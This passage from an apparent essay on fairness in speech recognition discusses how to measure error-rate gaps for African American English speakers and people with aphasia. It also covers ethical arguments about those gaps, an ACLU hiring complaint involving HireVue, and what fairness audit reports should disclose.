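| Worst-group error | How well does the system work for the group with the most errors? | Whether other people get something much better |
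| Share of unusable transcripts | How often does someone get a transcript they can't use? | Errors in the transcripts below the cut-off |

In the 2020 audit, for example, the ratio was 1.8 for errors but about 14 for unusable transcripts. A ratio also depends on whether we count errors or successes. A company could truthfully advertise that Qwen3-ASR makes three times as many errors on Black speakers as on white speakers, or that it is 94% as accurate for Black speakers, if accuracy is defined as 100% minus WER.

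The measures can also move in different directions when a developer changes a system. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, studied pruning, which means removing parts of a trained network to make it cheaper to run. They connected the encoder from Whisper large-v2 to an LLM, removed the encoder's top layers two at a time, and retrained the projector between them at each step. These are the error rates on Fair-Speech:

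| Layers removed | Everyone | Asian speakers | Black speakers | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 13.7% | 27.2% | 13.5 points | 2.0 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% | 15.0 points | 2.1 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 16.3% | 34.3% | 18.0 points | 2.1 |
| 6 | 32.0% | 22.2% | 42.8% | 20.6 points | 1.9 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 24.5 points | 1.9 |

Removing two layers improved the average but raised the error rate for Black speakers by 0.9 points, a harm that a developer who checked only the average would have missed. That increase is less certain than its p-value of 0.009 suggests, because the researchers resampled utterances rather than speakers and trained each version only once. Removing more layers had much larger effects. With eight layers removed, the absolute gap had nearly doubled while the ratio had fallen slightly, so anyone who looked only at the ratio would conclude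 that heavy pruning had made the system a little fairer.

Combining accuracy and fairness into one score doesn't solve this problem. *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (2025) proposes a score that rises by about three points if a system's WER halves, and by the same amount if its fairness score doubles. A developer could therefore make up for less fairness with more accuracy, and a reader who saw only the total wouldn't know. The fairness calculation also first rescales the groups' error rates so that the best group gets 100 and the worst gets 0. With only two groups, one would get 100 and the other 0 whether their error rates differed by one percentage point or thirty.

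### When does a gap wrong someone?

The simplest complaint is unequal service. Markl (2022), in *Language variation and algorithmic bias*, distinguishes between "degraded service", where a product works less well for some people, and the adverse decisions that errors can lead to, for example in hiring. How serious the harm is depends on the setting and on how much someone relies on the system. Both kinds of harm can occur even if the developers aren't prejudiced.

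Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue that a gap can also be disrespectful. Every recogniser sorts sounds into words, which is morally neutral. They think the sorting becomes wrongful discrimination when the errors fall systematically on people whose speech others already look down on, because it treats their speech as less worthy of accurate recognition. They also use Deborah Hellman's idea of compounding injustice, in which a decision adds a new harm to an old injustice. This would explain why a gap for AAE speakers might be worse than an equal gap for people who talk fast.

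Software has no attitude towards anyone, so any disrespect must lie in what people decide to build and sell. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* argues that developers set a language policy when they choose whose speech to collect, even if nobody writes the policy down: "Inaction, therefore, is action." Markl cites a former engineer's account that a manager at Apple said the company wasn't developing AAE recognition because its products were for "the premium market". If the account is accurate, this case is easy to judge. A small team that had no idea its system did badly on AAE would be harder to judge, but large companies have had good reason to check since at least 2020.

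Choi and Choi apply their argument to gaps that are "systematic and persistent", such as 95% accuracy for standard dialects and 70% for AAE. They don't say how large a gap must be to count as disrespectful, so two people could accept the principle and still disagree about whether Whisper's 0.8-point gap does.

Some speakers may also have to work harder than others to get the same result. Suppose two people both order a pizza by voice, but one takes 30 seconds and the other takes three minutes because she has to keep repeating herself. Choi and Choi call this extra time "temporal taxation". They estimate that recognition errors could add two or three minutes to a five-minute customer service call for an AAE speaker, assuming that each error takes 10 to 15 seconds to fix, which implies 8 to 18 corrections per call. They didn't time any real calls, so the estimate is only an illustration. To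 measure the burden, they recommend that audits compare how long different groups take to finish the same task.

Markl also points out that a recogniser with no accuracy gap can still do harm. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't settle whether a system should be used at all. A hiring tool could transcribe everyone perfectly and then rank applicants by how "professional" they sound. In some American prisons, companies use Amazon's speech recognition to monitor inmates' calls. Errors in those transcripts could lead to false accusations, but better recognition of AAE would subject more of its speakers to effective surveillance without their consent.

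### Harder speech and equally bad service

A gap in accuracy may arise because some speech is harder to transcribe, as mumbling and speech on a noisy street clearly are. One way to test whether this explains a dialect gap would be to give the same recordings to listeners who know the dialect well. If they transcribe both groups equally accurately, the recordings contain enough information and a better recogniser could in principle close the gap. The Philadelphia court reporters transcribed AAE poorly, but this doesn't settle the question, because the researchers chose them for their certification and not for their knowledge of the dialect.

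Even if some speech is inherently harder to recognize, its speakers may still be owed an alternative. Choi and Choi compare speech recognition to buildings, which should be accessible to wheelchair users by default rather than modified on request. We can reject parts of this analogy and still think an employer shouldn't score interviews with software that can't transcribe some applicants.

Another reply is that developers can equalise error rates by making the system worse for everyone. Kolluri and colleagues found a similar effect with age. The gap between age groups narrowed as they removed layers from the model, but only because accuracy fell more slowly for the oldest speakers, who had the most errors to begin with, than for the others. Equality therefore can't be the only goal, and worst-group error is a useful check because it rises when every group's error rises.

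But worst-group error isn't enough when people compete with each other. Replacing wav2vec 2.0 with Qwen3-ASR would give everyone a far better transcript, which is most of what matters to someone dictating a text message. The difference in accuracy still matters to a Black applicant whose interview transcript has three times as many errors as a white rival's.

### Race as a proxy for dialect

Many Black Americans use few AAE features, and some people who aren't Black use many. In the 2020 audit, the Black speakers from Rochester had error rates close to those of white Californians. The average error rate for Black speakers can therefore be far from the rate for almost any of them. If a system had an error rate of 15% on speakers who use few AAE features and 40% on speakers who use many, and each group made up half the sample, the average would be 27.5%.

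Other traits can also be correlated with race in a dataset. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Fair-Speech with three models. Men seemed to have about twice the error rate of women, but the men in the dataset were much more likely to be Black. The overall difference disappeared when the researchers compared men and women of similar age, ethnicity, first language and social background. The disadvantage for Black speakers remained after the same kind of comparison.

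Herron and colleagues suggest relying less on group labels and more on features of speech, such as dialect density or speaking rate. This would help developers see what to fix. But someone who knows the dialect has to listen to the recordings, which is expensive, and annotators don't always agree.

Audits should report race as well as dialect density. If the racial gap vanished when researchers compared only people with the same density, that would show that dialect caused the gap, but Black customers would still be getting worse transcripts. Race also matters after an error, since Black participants reacted more strongly than white participants to identical failures by a voice assistant. Reporting both can show who gets the errors and what about their speech is associated with them.

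### Who should choose the written form?

Whether a transcript should keep "she happy" or change it to "she is happy" depends on its purpose, but someone has to decide which version counts as correct.

Choi, Teleki and colleagues, in *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, argue that evaluating a system against only one transcription style can itself be unjust, because it treats one group's conventions as the truth. They tested this on people with aphasia, a language impairment that often causes pauses, restarts and repetitions. Trained transcribers made three reference transcripts of the same nine hours of speech. One was verbatim, one removed the disfluencies, and one followed legal practice by keeping hesitations but tidying up some slips. These are the error rates for one Rev AI system:

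| Reference | Speakers without aphasia | Speakers with non-fluent aphasia | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 4.0% | 17.5% | 13.5 points | 4.3 |
| Legal | 5.7% | 19.6% | 13.9 points | 3.4 |
| Disfluencies removed | 8.8% | 30.4% | 21.7 points | 3.5 |

The recordings and the system's output were the same in every row. Switching from the verbatim reference to the cleaned-up one increased the absolute gap by 60% but reduced the ratio. Only 12 speakers had non-fluent aphasia, and we can't tell from these results how large the effect would be for AAE, where the difference between references is often grammatical.

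Choi and colleagues recommend reporting the range of error rates across legitimate styles, or listing the rate for each. For AAE, the list is much better, because a range alone wouldn't show whether a system had changed the speaker's grammar.

Software could also store both versions. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for building dialect collections, recommends keeping the original form, a standardised form and a record of the rules that connect them. The record should include which changes lose information. Adding "is" to "she happy" loses little meaning, but if software changes habitual "be" to "is", nobody can recover the habitual meaning from the standardised version alone.

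Who should decide whether a transcript keeps the words as spoken depends on whose words they are and what the transcript is for. People dictating their own messages can choose if the software offers a setting. A witness usually can't choose, so the safest record keeps the words as spoken, together with the audio. The developer's default matters in both cases, because many users will never change it.

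Communities can also help write the transcription rules. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes guidelines that researchers drafted from public videos and developed with community members. The guidelines keep words from ancestral languages and add an English translation, preserve tags such as "unna" at the end of a sentence, and can grow as new examples come up. CORAAL's rule also preserves grammar, but linguists wrote it for research. AAE speakers may not want the same rule for captions or medical notes, and they may disagree among themselves. Markl argues that communities should have a say in how technology represents their language, including the option of refusing it.

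### Complaints and legal duties

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a job discrimination complaint that involves speech recognition. *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) concerns D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who worked for the financial software company Intuit and applied for promotion to seasonal manager in 2024. She had to record a video interview on a HireVue platform that can transcribe answers and score them automatically.

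The complaint alleges that the software was unlikely to transcribe her deaf accent accurately, that some of the audio had no subtitles, and that Intuit failed to provide the human captioning she had requested. After rejecting her, the company sent feedback advising her to "practice active listening". Intuit had previously used software to check how closely employees followed a script on customer calls, and according to the complaint, the software marked her down because it misrecognised her words.

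The ACLU alleges violations of the Americans with Disabilities Act, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and Colorado's anti-discrimination law. The law firm Proskauer reports that the ACLU filed the complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. No decision seems to be public. The claim about the transcript relies largely on published research, including the 2020 audit, rather than on a measured error rate for D.K.'s interview.

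The federal laws in the complaint cover race and disability. An AAE speaker who brought a similar claim under the race provision would have to connect the errors to race, not only to dialect, which is another reason for audits to report results by both race and dialect.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires fairness audits of automated hiring tools. Choi and Choi want such audits to measure the time and effort that different groups spend, as well as their outcomes. They also note that the Americans with Disabilities Act usually leaves it to the individual to request an accommodation. This works badly for recognition errors, because an applicant who never sees the transcript can't know that she needs an accommodation.

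Passing an audit doesn't mean much unless we know what it covered. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* notes that by 2022 HireVue had passed an independent audit, which found its training data balanced by race, gender, region and job title. But nobody had studied whether the system was biased by accent.

### What an audit report should disclose

The basic result should be each group's error rate, averaged over speakers rather than clips. Suppose one person contributes 90 clips with an error rate of 10%, and another contributes 10 clips with a rate of 50%. Averaging over clips gives 14%, which mostly reflects the first person's rate, while averaging over speakers gives 30%.

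The number of speakers also determines how small a gap the audit can detect. Herron and colleagues give this formula for the number needed in each group:

n > 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers, and δ is the gap. The z values depend on how much certainty the auditor wants, and 1.96 and 0.84 are common choices. If speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 35 speakers per group, and detecting a 5-point gap takes about 140. Recording more speech from the same people makes each person's error rate more precise, but it doesn't replace additional speakers.

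A reader who wants to check or repeat the audit would also need to know:

- **The system:** its version, the test date and the settings, and whether its developer may have trained it on the test recordings.
- **The speakers:** how many there were in each group, who assigned the labels, and how much of the dialect they used. Results for combinations such as Black men are useful where there are enough people.
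- **The recordings:** the task, the equipment and the level of background noise for each group.
- **The reference transcripts:** who made them, whether they knew the dialect, how they handled its grammar, and the normalisation rules. If several written forms are legitimate, the report should give a score for each.
- **The gaps:** the absolute gap, the ratio and the highest group error rate, with uncertainty calculated by resampling speakers. The report should also give the share of transcripts above a stated cut-off, and explain why that cut-off makes sense for the intended use.
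- **Exclusions:** anyone the auditors left out. Herron and colleagues removed speakers with extremely high error rates to get a better estimate for typical speakers, but those may be the people the system fails most badly.
- **Effort:** for live products, how many attempts people needed, how long they took and how many gave up.
- **Changes since the last version:** results for every group on the same recordings. Metzger and colleagues observe that developers already use benchmarks to check that a new model hasn't become worse at mainstream English, and the same check would show whether an update had made it worse for anyone else.
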